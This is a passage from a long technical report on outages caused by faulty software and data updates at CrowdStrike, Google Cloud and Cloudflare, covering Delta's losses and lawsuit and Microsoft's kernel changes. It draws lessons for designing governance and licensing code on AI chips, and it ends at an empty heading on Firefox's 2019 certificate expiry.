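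Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the outage affected about a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. Healthcare and banking companies bore 57% of the loss, though they account for only 20% of the group's revenue. Parametrix put the average loss at $143 million for an airline and $6 million for an affected manufacturer. Yet by its figures, average revenue was similar, at about $31 billion for the airlines and $26 billion for all the manufacturers in the group.

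Parametrix doesn't say how many computers crashed at each company, so differences in that number may explain part of the gap. But what the computers were used for probably mattered more. Fortune (2024) reported that the outage hit airlines' systems for checking in passengers and for calculating an aircraft's weight and balance before take-off. A flight cannot leave without that calculation, while a factory may be able to keep running for a day without its office computers. Microsoft likewise said that the crash had broad effects, despite hitting less than 1% of Windows machines, because CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. The harm from a faulty update to AI chips would also depend on both how many chips stopped and which jobs they were running.

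Insurers expected to pay only a small part of the total. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies bear much of a loss themselves before their policies pay. Fortune (2024) reported similar forecasts of insured losses, with the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimating $300 million to $1 billion and the analytics firm CyberCube estimating $400 million to $1.5 billion. Some claims were still in dispute two years later. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reported in July that United was suing one insurer for its $5 million share of a claim that seven others had paid. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports an insurer's response that third parties have already fully compensated United.

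### Why Delta took longer than its rivals

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. In a regulatory filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), it estimated that it lost $380 million in revenue, mainly through refunds and compensation to passengers, and spent another $170 million on items such as travellers' expenses and crews. It saved $50 million on fuel, for a net loss of $500 million. Delta calculated this figure itself and based its legal claim on it. The figure is about three and a half times Parametrix's average for an airline.

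On Monday 22 July Delta cancelled about 20% of its flights, according to Skift's *Delta’s Meltdown Enters Day 4 After IT Outage*, although American and United had restored their operations. By early Tuesday it had cancelled 11% of that day's flights, compared with 1% at United and less than 1% at American, according to McCarthy's *Delta Air Lines Still Cancelling Flights Due to Friday’s CrowdStrike Outage*. American and United are the useful comparisons because the outage had disrupted them too. Southwest also cancelled few flights, but it did not use CrowdStrike.

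Delta said that more than half of its IT systems ran on Windows. Its staff had to repair and restart each affected system by hand, then synchronise the applications. The greatest difficulty was crew scheduling. A cancellation can leave pilots and flight attendants in the wrong city, which threatens their next flight as well. Delta's scheduling system could not process so many changes, so the airline had trouble locating its crews and kept cancelling flights after its rivals had recovered. On 24 July its chief executive, Ed Bastian, told customers that the worst was over.

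The US Department of Transportation investigated why Delta had taken so long to recover. It classed the cancellations as "controllable", meaning the airline was responsible for them, according to AutismIT Wiki's encyclopedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported the end of the investigation in June 2026.

### Delta's case against CrowdStrike

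Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. According to Gizmodo, Delta alleges gross negligence and computer trespass, the latter on the ground that CrowdStrike had promised not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. CrowdStrike admits that the update was flawed. But according to ch-aviation, it argues that its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's systems and that Georgia law does not allow Delta's tort claims (claims for wrongs other than breach of contract).

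Reuters reported that the judge's May 2025 ruling let Delta pursue much of its case, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge had dismissed most of it. Claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission dropped out of the case, but the claims of gross negligence and trespass survived. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the contract to cap any remaining liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, less than a fiftieth of what Delta seeks. Courts often refuse to apply such caps to gross negligence, so Delta could recover much more if it proves that claim.

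The two companies also disagree about the help CrowdStrike offered during the recovery. Bastian said CrowdStrike had offered Delta nothing beyond free consulting advice. CrowdStrike said its chief executive, George Kurtz, had personally offered Bastian help and received no reply, according to Fortune (2024). The dispute matters because the faulty update explains why Delta's computers crashed but not why Delta took days longer than United to recover. If the case reaches trial, CrowdStrike could argue that Delta's own systems and decisions caused much of the loss.

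According to ch-aviation, the May 2025 ruling allowed the case to proceed towards discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence, and then trial. Delta also faces claims from its passengers. In January 2026 a federal judge allowed them to pursue some previously dismissed claims (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*).

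## Changes at CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and the dispute over kernel access

Since the outage, CrowdStrike has released its content files in stages, as it already did with its code. Microsoft now requires staged release from every antivirus company that wants to keep its drivers on Windows. In November 2026, Microsoft also released a way for security products to work outside the kernel. CrowdStrike plans to use it but also wants to keep a driver in the kernel.

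### Rings for content

CrowdStrike first fixed the mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values by making the sensor supply the missing value. It used the new build check to confirm that no other Template Type, on any operating system, had the same error. The interpreter on the customer's machine now checks whether it has received the number of values that the content requires. CrowdStrike also ran fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of random or malformed data to see whether it fails. It began with the Template Type for named pipes and was extending the tests to other content in August 2024.

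The larger change was to how content reaches customers. Each new Template Instance goes first to a small group of machines called canaries. If they run normally, CrowdStrike promotes the instance to successively wider groups, called rings. After each promotion, it waits, gathers data from the machines, and rolls the instance back if it finds a problem. Adam Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security in September 2024 that the rings begin with CrowdStrike's own computers, followed by customers who volunteer as early adopters and then everyone else. He said the company was now treating content as code, which he did not believe was standard in the industry.

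CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a more automated version. A Content Distribution System moves each release from ring to ring, guided by "golden signals", a few measurements that show whether a system is healthy. A machine stuck in a crash cannot report it, so a system like this must also detect when machines stop reporting. CrowdStrike also has a new laboratory that tests thousands of combinations of operating system, kernel, hardware and other companies' software. But *One Year Later* does not give the ring sizes or the bake time, so an outsider cannot work out how many machines a fault like the one in July 2024 would now reach.

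CrowdStrike has also tried to make recovery automatic. Its Windows and Mac sensors can now detect repeated crashes and switch the machine to a safe mode. That would have spared many technicians a trip to the affected machines in 2024. But if the safe mode leaves some protection off, it also gives attackers a reason to cause crashes. This problem would be worse on an AI chip, because the person who physically controls the chip may be the one who wants its governance code to fail.

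### What customers can delay

Customers can now hold back new content as well as new versions of the sensor, with separate schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical servers. According to CrowdStrike's *Default content update policy*, a customer can set each category of content to early access, general availability or paused, and can add a delay in hours. Customers can also pin a machine to one version of the content. When Representative Troy Carter asked whether CrowdStrike could override these choices in an emergency, Meyers said it could not.

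*Content update policy*, a page in CrowdStrike's developer documentation, includes a sample "conservative" policy for critical systems. The sample policy holds all four categories of content updates until general availability, then delays three of them further.

| Category of content | Further delay |
|---|---|
| Sensor operations | 72 hours |
| System critical | 48 hours |
| Vulnerability management | 24 hours |
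| Rapid response | None |

The file that crashed Windows in July 2024 was Rapid Response Content. If that category still covers the same kind of file, a hospital that copied this policy would delay every update except the type that caused the outage. It would still benefit from CrowdStrike's earlier deployment rings, but it would have no extra delay to protect it if a fault got through them.

A delay also protects a customer only if other customers run the update during that time and CrowdStrike would notice their machines crashing. If every customer chose the same 24-hour delay, they would all receive the update together a day later, after it had run only on CrowdStrike's own machines. CrowdStrike therefore needs enough early adopters, with varied enough computers, for the delay to give customers in later rings much protection.

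An authority governing AI chips could copy CrowdStrike's rings more easily than the controls it gave customers over updates. CrowdStrike's customers want protection, so they have a reason to accept new content eventually. An AI company that dislikes a new rule could use such controls to pause it forever. The authority might instead let operators choose an installation date within a fixed window, which would spread out the installations without letting anyone avoid the rule.

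### What an hour's delay costs

Security companies have a better reason than most to send updates quickly. CrowdStrike's new patterns often describe attacks already under way, as the July 2024 patterns did. Meyers told the House hearing that threats change "sometimes minute by minute". Until a machine receives a pattern, it cannot use it to detect the attack. At 10 to 12 updates a day, a machine on a 72-hour delay would be 30 to 36 updates behind.

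A rough calculation can compare the harm from delaying updates with the harm from crashes. Suppose each new pattern would catch an attack on one machine every two hours, somewhere among CrowdStrike's customers. Holding each of the year's 4,000 or so updates for one hour would then mean about 2,000 missed detections. Meyers said that nothing like the July outage had happened in the previous decade, and one crash of 8.5 million machines every ten years averages 850,000 machines a year. If an hour's hold prevented nearly all of those crashes, it would be worthwhile as long as a missed detection did less harm, on average, than 425 crashed computers. A 24-hour hold would mean 48,000 missed detections, and the break-even point would fall to about 18 computers.

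The attack rate is invented, and the true figure could be far higher or lower. A single ransomware attack can disable thousands of computers, but many missed detections would do no harm because the sensor also contains machine-learning models that do not depend on the new patterns. The calculation is more useful for comparing a short hold with a long one. Canaries would have revealed the July fault within minutes, so the first hour of waiting would have prevented almost all the damage, and the next 23 would have added little except exposure to attack. Longer holds help with faults that develop slowly, such as a program that uses up a computer's memory over time.

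Changes to the rules for AI chips would seldom be as urgent as CrowdStrike's updates. If a government lowered the amount of computing power that a company could use without permission, it could usually phase in the change over weeks. It would need to move faster to fix a flaw that operators were already using to evade the rules, and would then face a choice like CrowdStrike's between speed and a gradual rollout.

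### Microsoft's rules and its repair tool

Microsoft announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative in November 2024, part of which concerns how other companies release updates. Microsoft's *Windows security* sets out the principle that all updates to security products must be gradual, with deployment rings and monitoring. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), antivirus companies have had to meet new requirements since 1 April 2025 to keep their right to have drivers signed for Windows. Microsoft says these include testing and a process for responding to incidents.

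These rules cover the content files that Microsoft's certification leaves out. Microsoft could hardly inspect a dozen new files a day from every security company, so it regulates how the companies release them and can refuse to sign the drivers of a company that breaks the rules. This approach might be useful to a body overseeing AI chips if several manufacturers each wrote their own governance code. Refusing to sign a security company's drivers would be awkward, though, because it could also leave the company's customers without new versions of their protection.

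Quick Machine Recovery, which Microsoft released in August 2025, addresses the need for technicians to repair crashed computers in person. A Windows computer that cannot start falls back to the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system with its own repair tools. With the new feature turned on, this environment connects to the network, checks Windows Update for a fix and applies it. The normal copy of Windows is not running, so it cannot crash before the fix downloads, as it did on machines in 2024.

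Microsoft says that Quick Machine Recovery requires version 24H2 of Windows 11 and is off by default in the Pro and Enterprise editions, which large organisations use, so an administrator has to turn it on before an emergency. As of November 2025, the recovery environment could use a computer's existing wired network settings, and Microsoft had promised the same for company Wi-Fi. Someone must also work out the fix, which took CrowdStrike little more than an hour in 2024 but might take days for a less obvious fault.

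An AI chip would need an equivalent, a very simple second program that could fetch a good policy after the main governance code crashed. This program would have to avoid reading the faulty policy itself.

### Moving security products into user mode

The most ambitious part of the initiative is the Windows endpoint security platform. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private trial for selected security companies in mid-2025, and Microsoft's *What's next* announced general availability on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

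On the new platform, Windows itself monitors events such as a program starting or a file changing. It notifies the security product, which runs in user mode like an ordinary application and can have Windows block the event. The first release covers files, processes, the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of the system's internal resources. If the product crashes, Windows keeps running, but the machine may lack protection until the product restarts, so the design fails open in a crash.

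A bug in user-mode antivirus software can still disable a computer, despite Microsoft's claim that such bugs affect only the antivirus application. The claim holds for crashes like the one in July 2024, but a bad rule could block a program that Windows needs in order to start, making the computer unusable without a kernel crash. Microsoft evidently expects such cases, because the platform includes a way to recover from protection rules that cause trouble at start-up. Governance code on AI chips could cause the same problem if it wrongly refused all work, leaving the data centre idle even though the code had not crashed.

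The platform still lets other companies run drivers in the kernel. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it would continue to support these drivers and that some, such as graphics drivers, would stay in the kernel for performance reasons. It is adding safeguards for the drivers that remain, including isolation to limit how far a fault can spread.

### The case for staying in the kernel

At the 2024 hearing, Meyers accepted that kernel crashes do more damage than user-mode crashes, though he pointed out that both happen. The disagreement was about what a security product would lose by leaving the kernel.

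Like Microsoft's July 2024 analysis, Meyers cited full visibility and resistance to tampering as reasons for staying in the kernel. He also cited speed and the ability to stop a threat as it acts. As an example of tampering, he described Scattered Spider, a criminal group that regularly gains kernel privileges to disable security tools. Microsoft's analysis and CrowdStrike's root cause analysis both also stress early loading.

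Microsoft nevertheless recommended leaving only a minimal sensor in the kernel. It listed protections that Windows offers in user mode, including protected processes, which resist interference even from an administrator. Under questioning from Representative Laurel Lee, Meyers took a fairly close position. He said that using the kernel was the most effective method "with the current kernel architecture", but did not say that working outside it was impossible.

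The risk of tampering partly justifies keeping security tools in the kernel. CrowdStrike says that attackers exploit the tens of thousands of legitimate drivers that run in the Windows kernel, and an attacker who takes control of one can switch off a tool in user mode. But all kernel code shares the same memory, so an attacker in the kernel can also tamper with a security driver. The driver's main advantage is that it can detect the attacker entering the kernel, and a fairly small driver might be enough for that.

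None of this clearly requires the part of the product that reads new content files to run in the kernel. The best argument for keeping it there is speed, since a product that must approve each event before it happens will slow the computer down if every decision requires switching to user mode and back. But that part also handles constantly changing content, so it is the most likely to run into a new fault. Designers of governance code could split it from the start into a small, seldom-changed component that can stop the chip and another that reads new policies and can restart without taking the chip down.

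Some of Microsoft's critics doubt its motives. BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* reports that a commentator, Roth, considers CrowdStrike an outlier because it put so much of its customisable logic in a kernel driver. On this view, Microsoft is using one company's mistake to promote its own position. Kernel drivers themselves are common among security companies. *Bob and Alice in Kernel Land Part 2* counts at least 1,608 drivers associated with security products in a list of 2,069, and finds 637 companies that make endpoint security products with such drivers. Roth's argument depends on how many of those drivers interpret frequently changing content, which the count does not measure. Microsoft does have a commercial interest, since it sells a competing product, Defender, and its rivals will now depend on an interface that it designs.

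### Evidence from Macs and Linux

CrowdStrike's Mac product weakens the claim that good protection needs a kernel driver. Since 2019, Apple has offered security companies an interface that lets macOS report events to a user-mode program and wait for its approval, much as Microsoft's platform now does. CrowdStrike's Falcon for Macs uses this interface. Swalwell asked Meyers whether Apple's restrictions were beneficial or made security software less effective. Meyers replied that each system had advantages and disadvantages, and he did not claim that Mac customers were less safe.

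He did point out that Apple has a tighter supply chain. Apple designs its computers and needs few drivers from other companies, while Windows has to support hardware from many manufacturers. A Windows attacker therefore has many more flawed drivers to exploit, so a user-mode tool that is safe enough on a Mac may be easier to disable on Windows. The Mac shows that the arrangement can work commercially, but is weaker evidence of how well the arrangement would withstand the attackers who concentrate on Windows.

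In June 2024 Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, warned customers about kernel crashes on one new version of its kernel and named CrowdStrike's sensor process in the warning. One engineer had also reported crashed Linux servers that April. Together, these reports suggest that the risk of crashes was not limited to Windows or to Channel File 291.

Both problems seem to have depended on the exact version of the operating system. Rings can miss such a fault. If no canary runs the affected version, the update will pass every early stage and then crash every machine that runs it, however long CrowdStrike waits between stages. The company's new laboratory addresses such faults more directly, provided it tests the right combination.

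### Did Europe keep the kernel open?

Shortly after the outage, a Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that an understanding with the European Commission prevented the company from closing off Windows as Apple had closed macOS. In 2009, after a competition complaint, Microsoft had agreed to give other companies' security products access to the same Windows interfaces that its own used.

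That promise required Microsoft to treat its rivals equally, but not to keep the kernel open. Microsoft could have moved Defender into user mode and offered rivals the same interfaces there, but it could not exclude them from the kernel while leaving Defender in it. The Commission replied in 2024 that Microsoft was free to adapt its security infrastructure within competition law and had not raised any security concerns about the promise.

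The undertaking did make the change harder, because Microsoft had to build something good enough for its own product as well. Microsoft also faced opposition from the security industry. It had tried to make the change with Windows Vista, years before the outage, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft plans to move security software out of the Windows kernel*. This time it has worked with the security companies from the start, although their support is conditional. Dark Reading's *Microsoft boosts device security Windows Resiliency Initiative* quotes ESET, a security company, as backing the change "if it demonstrates measurable improvements to stability".

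### What had moved by December 2026

The platform was available by then, but most of the products were not. In its November announcement, Microsoft listed Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint for the last quarter of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon, ESET's product and a preview version of Defender were due in the first quarter of 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI in the first half of 2027. Adopting the platform does not require a vendor to remove its kernel driver.

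CrowdStrike has indicated that it will keep some code in the kernel. In 2025 it promised to adopt user-mode features once they matched kernel code in effectiveness, security and performance. Alex Ionescu, its chief technology innovation officer, said in Microsoft's announcement that the platform would "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection. Montenegro (2026), in *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*, reports that Ionescu presented a redesigned sensor in September that relies less on kernel code. Much of the work to divide the sensor into separate modules was still planned or in private trials.

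Whether the redesign would prevent a repeat of July 2024 depends on where the Content Interpreter runs. If it runs in user mode, a file that makes it read a missing value should crash only one program, which Windows can restart. If it stays in the kernel driver, customers will still rely on CrowdStrike's checks and deployment rings to catch a bad file before it reaches them.

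## Faulty policy data at Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025

In 2025 Google and Cloudflare, a company whose servers relay traffic between websites and their visitors, had outages that resembled CrowdStrike's. In each case, new data reached the whole network within seconds and triggered a bug in code that had been running without trouble. The code was part of services that handle every request, whereas CrowdStrike's ran in the operating system's kernel. When the code crashed, the requests failed too. An AI chip that needed a licence to run would similarly depend on its governance code.

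### Google's quota check

Programs request storage, computing and other services from Google Cloud through its APIs. A program called Service Control first checks that the sender is authorized to make the request and has not exceeded its quota, the amount of a service it may use. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its rules from a database there. Google manages quotas worldwide, so the database copies any change to the other regions almost at once.

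Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's full copy of Google's incident report, traces the outage to code that Google added on 29 May 2025 for an extra kind of quota check. Google released the code region by region and saw no problems, but the code would run only when a policy required it, and none did yet.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change entered the database with some fields left blank by mistake. The change reached every region within seconds. Service Control read it, ran the new code and tried to use a value that did not exist. This is a null pointer error, the one case that CrowdStrike's interpreter checked for. Google's code had no way to handle it, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

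Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had released the new code with a "red button", Google's term for a switch that would turn off only that code. The switch was ready to send out after about 25 minutes and was in place everywhere by 40. The bad policy had spread in seconds, but stopping its effects took half an hour after the engineers found the cause.

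Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (Borrill, 2026) reports that the Google Cloud outage affected more than 70 services in more than 40 regions. Google did not say what share of requests had failed. According to its preliminary account, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, most regions recovered within two hours. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reports that Google declared the whole incident resolved after 7 hours and 27 minutes.

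### The surge of restarts

One of Google's larger regions, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The off switch had stopped the crashes there, but the many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the policy database they all read from.

A made-up example shows how such a surge can prevent recovery. Suppose 2,000 tasks start at once and each requests its policies from the database. The database answers 200 requests a second in order of arrival, and a task that has waited five seconds times out and sends a new request. In the first five seconds, 1,000 tasks get an answer. The other 1,000 time out and send new requests, but their old ones are still in the queue, so the database spends the next five seconds answering those. By then the new requests have expired too, and the cycle repeats. Half the tasks never start, even though the database is working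 at full speed.

If the operator starts only 100 tasks a second, the database keeps up and all 2,000 are running after 20 seconds. Google's engineers did something similar in us-central1, where they slowed the creation of new tasks and sent some of the traffic to other databases. Randomised exponential backoff is a common way to prevent the problem. Each task waits for a random time before trying again and waits longer, on average, after each failure. Service Control did not use this method, and Google promised to check that all its systems did.

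Service Control was already crashing in every region before the surge began, so it is hard to accept Borrill's claim that the surge, more than the null pointer, was the root cause of the outage. The surge does explain why one region still had problems two hours after the off switch was in place.

Licensed AI chips could produce a much larger surge. If a million chips each renewed a licence every 30 days, at evenly spaced times, the licence server would receive one request every 2.6 seconds. If a faulty policy made them all restart and request a licence within the same minute, the server would receive nearly 17,000 requests a second, about 43,000 times the usual rate. The authority could avoid this surge by letting a chip keep an unexpired licence through a restart.

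### Cloudflare's oversized file

Every request to a website that uses Cloudflare passes through a proxy, a program that runs a series of modules to filter out attacks. One of these modules, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program, or bot. The model bases its score on a list of the request's traits, called features. Cloudflare builds a new feature file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot operators keep changing their methods.

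Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions. Cloudflare built the feature file with a query that retrieved the names of all the columns in a certain table, without specifying where the table was. The account that ran the query had previously had access to only one listing of the table. The new permissions, which Cloudflare introduced at 11:05 UTC to improve security, also gave it access to a second listing, for the underlying storage. The query then returned both sets of columns, and the file filled up with duplicates.

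The proxy reserves memory for up to 200 features. The model was using about 60, but the new file had more than 200. (Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120, so the list must have more than tripled or started with more than 60.) The proxy's code checked the number against the limit, which is the kind of bounds check that CrowdStrike's interpreter lacked, and correctly returned an error. But the programmers had written the next step as though loading the file could never fail, so the error crashed the program. A bounds check therefore gives little protection unless the programmer also decides what the machine should do when the check fails.

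The failures were intermittent at first because Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions to one part of the database at a time. Every five minutes, the query ran on some part of the database and produced a bad file if that part had the new permissions, or a good file if it did not. The whole network received each file. Staging the database change therefore limited how often the network received a bad file, but not how many servers received it.

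The on-and-off pattern also made the cause harder to find. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in customers' traffic, but the engineers didn't focus on restoring an old version of the feature file until 13:37. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had sent a working version to the whole network by 14:30, which restored most traffic. Cloudflare's dashboard was then slow until about 15:30 because people who had been unable to log in all tried at once. Everything was working by 17:06.

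Cloudflare called this its worst outage since 2019 and the only one since then to stop most of its core traffic, but it did not publish the percentage of traffic affected. It later gave the duration as about two hours and ten minutes, although the times in its own report suggest about three hours.

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of the proxy, and the two versions failed differently. The new version returned error pages, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real visitors. The second failure is in some ways more troubling, because a score of zero looks like a real measurement. If a fault in an AI chip's governance code set a usage counter to zero, an inspector might conclude that the chip had been idle.

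### A kill switch that caused an outage

On 5 December Cloudflare had a shorter outage while protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. To inspect requests for attacks that used the flaw, its proxy needed to hold up to a megabyte of each request in memory, instead of 128 kilobytes. While Cloudflare was gradually introducing this change, its engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing security rules could not handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic and nobody needed it at the time, so the engineers turned it off.

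To do so, they used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a problematic rule. Cloudflare (2025), in the report it published that day, says that staff followed the standard procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule, but because of a years-old bug, it then tried to record the results of running it. There were no results, so the code failed on a missing value, and visitors received errors.

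The kill switch worked through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts followed at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The roughly 25-minute outage affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

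The other 72% were unaffected because the fault required both the old proxy and a particular set of Cloudflare's rules. The new proxy, written in a different programming language, did not have the bug. In November the new proxy had failed outright while the old one kept running. Having two separately written programs therefore limited the damage both times, though Cloudflare had both only because it was replacing one with the other. Separately written governance code from each AI chip manufacturer might limit damage in a similar way, but there would be more code to test and more places for an operator to find a weakness.

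Google used an off switch to end its outage. Cloudflare, which had promised after its November failure to create more global kill switches, caused another outage when it used a kill switch. These switches are still worth having, but each is rarely used code, and engineers need to test it on every kind of rule it might have to disable. They also need to test how the rest of the program behaves once the rule is gone.

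### Why staging the code did not help

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company already released software in stages. A new version goes first to employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those who use the free service. If the measurements at any stage look wrong, the system automatically returns to the previous version. Configuration changes went through a separate system, Quicksilver, which delivers each change to 90% of servers within seconds.

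Google had also rolled out its code region by region, but no policy used the new check at the time, so the rollout did not expose the bug. The rollout could have limited the damage only if the bad policy had arrived while some regions still had the old code. Once every region had the new code, a single record could trigger the bug everywhere.

Google says that a feature flag would have caught the problem, but this claim may be too confident. A feature flag is a setting that keeps new code switched off until engineers turn it on, usually for a few users at a time. Google would have turned the check on for its own internal projects first. But the blank fields were a mistake, and engineers testing the check would probably have written a complete policy, which would have worked. The flag could then have been on everywhere by the time the incomplete policy arrived. The flag would have helped if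 Google's tools left those fields blank every time, or if the bad policy had arrived while the check was still off in most regions.

Sending the policy itself out in stages would have been more reliable. If Google had sent it to one region out of 40 and waited ten minutes, its engineers would have seen Service Control crash there and could have kept the policy from the other 39. Google promised to stage the rollout of all data that it copies worldwide, whatever the business need for immediate consistency. The drawback is that regions will hold different data for a while, so a customer whose quota Google had just cut might still use the old allowance in regions that had not yet received the change.

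Staging is harder for data that changes as often as Cloudflare's feature file. If each file took half an hour to reach the whole network and a new one appeared every five minutes, six files would be spreading at once, and engineers might struggle to tell which had caused a fault. Cloudflare could send out only every sixth file, but it would then react more slowly to new bots. It would also need to compare error rates on the first servers with those on the rest, because a crash on 1% of machines barely changes the network's overall error rate.

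Fast distribution is more useful for undoing a change than for introducing one. On 5 December, the system that had spread the fault in about a minute spread the correction just as fast. This suggests releasing new data in stages while allowing an immediate return to data that has already worked on the same software. That return still needs some care because a surge of restarts may follow.

### When checks should fail open

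Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that it could keep serving requests when one check failed. Failing open makes sense for quotas, because customers might exceed their allowance during a 40-minute fault, but that is a much smaller problem than a worldwide outage. Service Control also checks whether requests are authorised, and failing open there could expose customers' private data. Google did not distinguish between quota and authorisation checks in its report. Separating them may matter more than making them fail open, because on 12 June a bug in a quota check also stopped authorisation checks that had no fault.

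Bot detection could also reasonably fail open. Suppose 30 of every 100 requests to a website come from bots. In November the site might have lost all 100. If the module had failed open, the site would have served its 70 human visitors, along with the bots, for those three hours. Cloudflare Access, which controls logins to companies' internal systems, is a poor candidate for failing open because one intruder could do more harm than several hours without logins.

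Cloudflare had to make such choices on the day of Google's outage. It kept settings for many of its products in Workers KV, a system that relied partly on an outside cloud provider. Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) says the company had moved to a single provider earlier that year, knowing that this increased the risk. The provider failed on 12 June. The resulting outage at Cloudflare lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes, and about 90% of requests to Workers KV failed, according to *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025).

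Cloudflare had designed Access to fail closed when it could not retrieve a user's identity, so it refused every login that depended on one. Gateway, which applies companies' rules to their employees' internet traffic, also blocked traffic it could not check. For Turnstile, which tests whether a visitor is human, Cloudflare chose to let people through by using kill switches to turn off the failing parts. As a result, the token showing that a visitor had passed the test could work more than once. Hartman and Desai acknowledge that an attacker might have reused a token to get past the check.

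Cloudflare's WARP software, which connects employees' devices to their company's network through Cloudflare, has an override for disconnecting the devices in an emergency. The override depended on Workers KV, so it also failed during the outage, when people were most likely to need it. An emergency override for AI chips would have the same weakness if it relied on the server that issued their ordinary policies.

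A control that fails closed can also lose its effect if people bypass it. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies to ask themselves, including who had approved emergency changes to their internet routing and whether staff had moved work to personal devices. A company that routed its traffic around Cloudflare to restore its website also lost Cloudflare's protection, as if Cloudflare had failed open.

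The two kinds of harm are hard to compare because outages are much easier to measure. Cloudflare could report that the December outage lasted 25 minutes and affected 28% of traffic, but it could not have counted all the attacks that a broken filter let through. Dekker (2025), in *Uncertainty in Security*, argues that nobody can say with much confidence how far a given security control reduces risk, which makes controls easy to add and hard to remove. After a large outage, a company may lean towards failing open because it can see the harm the outage did, even where missed attacks would do more.

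Cloudflare has since adopted a third option, which it calls failing stale. If a program cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last one that worked, as an AI chip might keep its last-known-good policy. If there is no earlier file, the program fails open or closed, depending on the product. This would have dealt with the November file, which the proxy had detected as too large. It would probably not have helped in December, because the instruction to turn off the testing tool looked valid and the error occurred only when the proxy applied it.

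### What Cloudflare had changed by 2026

In December 2025 Cloudflare made this work its top priority, under the name Code Orange, and set a deadline of the end of March 2026. It promised to release configuration in stages, to decide how each system should behave when something failed, and to make sure its staff could reach their tools in an emergency. During both outages, its own security systems had blocked engineers from the tools they needed.

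A change made as part of Code Orange caused an outage on 20 February 2026, as Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out. Some customers have Cloudflare announce their internet addresses to the rest of the network so that traffic can find them. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that a change to the system that manages these addresses withdrew some of them by mistake. The incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes and affected a quarter of the address blocks in that service, according to Cyber Security News. Staff had been removing addresses by hand, and Cloudflare was trying to automate this because it wanted all such changes to go through a safer process.

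Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that the project was complete. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and reverses it automatically if they are bad. It can handle data files like November's and control settings like December's. Cloudflare has also divided the system that runs customers' programs into separate groups, and updates the free customers' group first. Releases are still frequent because the stages overlap, and the system started more than 50 in one week.

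Cloudflare gave staff emergency backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April. It also wrote mandatory programming rules, and AI reviewers check every proposed change against them. Outside tests and build scripts, the rules ban the shortcut that let an oversized file cause November's crash.

Cloudflare says that these measures would have prevented both outages. That is plausible for November, when any one of several changes would have been enough. For December, it depends mainly on whether staff would have sent the kill switch through Snapstone. The engineers had a gradual system that day but used the fast one for a change that seemed harmless. Cloudflare says in the announcement that internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases", so some fast routes evidently remain.

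## The expired certificate that disabled Firefox add-ons in 2019

On 4 May 2019, most add-ons for the Firefox browser stopped working because a certificate that Mozilla, its maker, had issued two years earlier expired. Unlike the outages at CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare, this one happened without anyone sending out a change. Operating licences for AI chips would also have expiry dates, so they could fail in the same way.

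### One certificate behind nearly every add-on

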